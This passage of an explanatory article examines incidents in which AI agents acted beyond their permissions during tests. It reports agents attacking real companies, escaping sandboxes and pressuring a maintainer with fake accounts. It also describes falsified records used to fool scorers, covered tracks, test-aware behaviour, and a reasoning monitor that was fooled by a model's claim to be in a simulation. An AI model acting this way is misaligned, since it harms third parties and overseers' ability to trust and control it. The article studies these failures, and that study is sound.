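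The research model stopped by itself once it recognised the name of a real company, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment and let the model take up to 10 more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for each further set of 10 actions, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and an 82% chance within 300. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

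The length of the task seems to have helped cause the agent's decision in only one of the two attacks, though a one-hour limit would probably have prevented both. Opus 4.7 turned to the real company only after a very long stretch of failure. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions, and the long run gave it time to carry the plan out.

Anthropic's normal filters against cyberattacks would have blocked the three main incidents. A separate check in its programming product would have blocked 66% of the actions Mythos 5 took and 55% of those Opus 4.7 took, but only 7% of the research model's. One monitor that reads a model's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 case, because it too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. It flagged about half when Anthropic hid the reasoning from it.

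### The UK institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, and no network was misconfigured this time. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do.

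AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026).

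AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so it could recognise the harm, but this did not restrain it during a task. An open network or a mistaken belief about a simulation does not easily explain this behaviour, and of all the incidents, this one most strongly supports the goal explanation.

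The result is also worse than Anthropic's, since Mythos 5 abandoned its route in Anthropic's replays when it was told plainly that the target was live. The two sets of testers used different statements and inserted them at different moments, and a model that responds to one wording may not respond to another.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be smaller than it looks if they behaved well because they recognised a test. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, however, suspecting a test seemed to make behaviour worse. Its newest models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said their surroundings were fake. The effect probably depends on what the model thinks the test is for. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to behave well, as Claude Opus 4 mostly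 did in the blackmail scenario, while one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise may conclude that attacking is allowed. Researchers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse, or always better, than what they measure.

### Capability or training?

In two sets of tests by Anthropic, a less capable model misbehaved more often than a more capable one, which suggests that capability is not the main cause of misconduct. The first was a simulated hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model that Anthropic considers more capable, did so in 33%. The second set consisted of ordinary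 programming and data tasks that a model could not finish without leaving its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model, had the highest rate, at 70%.

The differences seem to come largely from training. Anthropic had prepared some deliberately impossible training tasks, in which the model was rewarded for admitting that it could not succeed. It left them out of the final version's training, partly because employees found that version of Mythos 5 more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a partly trained version of the model on more tasks of this kind. That model's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

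A simplified recreation of the Hugging Face attack gave every model a task that it couldn't complete honestly and the same deliberately easy way to cheat. None of eight released Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had purposely trained to cheat on its tests attacked it in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. In this simulation, an impossible task and an easy way to cheat were therefore not enough to cause an attack. The model also needed a habit of getting a pass by any available means, which training can supply.

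Capability still affects how much damage misconduct does. Few earlier models could have kept up a real attack for 30 hours, however willing they were. But the Claude results suggest that a developer can make a model both more capable and less inclined to misbehave. That is encouraging for anyone who expects the danger to grow automatically with intelligence, although Anthropic is judging its own products, in simulations that its models often recognized as simulations. METR is independently investigating the incidents.

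### The sceptical reading and the worried one

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, accepts that incidents like these reveal a real problem, in which an AI system achieves its objective in a way its operator did not intend. But in an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu, he warned against treating each incident as evidence of "rogue AI". He said the scenario in which AI rapidly becomes too intelligent for people to control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". He also suspects the companies' motives, because stories about dangerously able agents advertise those agents, attract investment and may encourage regulation that puts the largest companies at the centre.

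Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Anadolu that the publicity theory had become harder to believe as the cases accumulated. He compares such agents to the genie of folklore, which grants a wish in a way the person never wanted. He thinks they misread the context and act on their misunderstanding, without malice. In his example, a traveller's flight is full, so the agent breaks into the airline's database to get a seat.

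Schneier has the stronger argument about publicity. AISI sells no models, and OpenAI's own records show agents breaking rules in ways that would be bad publicity. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* describes 53 cases in which OpenAI's agents put users' images on outside websites, and another in which an experimental agent got into an Australian government health statistics service because something had blocked its research. OpenAI apologised for the intrusion. None of these cases involved a hacking exercise, and neither did the case of the Melbourne agent that cancelled a stranger's place in a Pilates class.

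His claim that it is "happening everywhere" is less well supported. The summer's incidents have much in common, and incidents that share a cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Irregular, a testing company, built the exercises in Anthropic's cases and also ran the test in which a Meta model entered another company's systems. In the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's case, testers had told the models to hack something and had removed filters that customers normally have. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's caution that its first three cases were not a controlled comparison.

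Thickstun is right that nothing here resembles an agent with plans of its own. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. But some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records to fool the scorer, and Mythos 5 tried to cover its tracks in AISI's test. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

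### Changing one condition at a time

A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same job and vary only its length, then only the agent's freedom to act. Researchers might ask an agent to repair a company's booking software, in versions that need 50, 500 or 5,000 actions. At each length, one group of agents could only propose changes, another could make them in a sandbox, and a third could also reach a realistic imitation of the internet. Every version would have an honest solution, clear limits and a working way to give up. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with one of those three features removed.

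To identify the cause of misconduct, researchers would have to count violations per action as well as per run. An agent with a constant 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each action would break one in about 5% of runs with 50 actions and in more than 99% of runs with 5,000. The longer job would look far more dangerous even though the agent was no more willing to misbehave at the end than at the start. If the chance per action rose during the job in a fair and well-guarded test, that would be strong evidence that long pursuit of a goal is itself a cause. If violations became common only after the researchers removed the honest solution or the way out, the design of the tests would be the main cause. A rise that depended only on wider access would suggest that the agent's permissions were the cause.

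The effect of capability needs a separate comparison, because models that differ in capability usually differ in training as well. Researchers could test several versions from one training run, or one model with more or less time to think, on the same tasks.

Anthropic's replays come close to part of this design. They keep the model and the situation fixed while changing the evidence, the permission or the chance to quit, and the experiment with reminders measures how an instruction's effect weakens over a few turns. But the replays begin in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong, so the model may partly be continuing the behavior already in its record. They also don't compare short and long versions of the same job. Anthropic says it is now extending its tests to runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents. If it varies these factors separately, the results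 could show how much of the misconduct comes from length alone.
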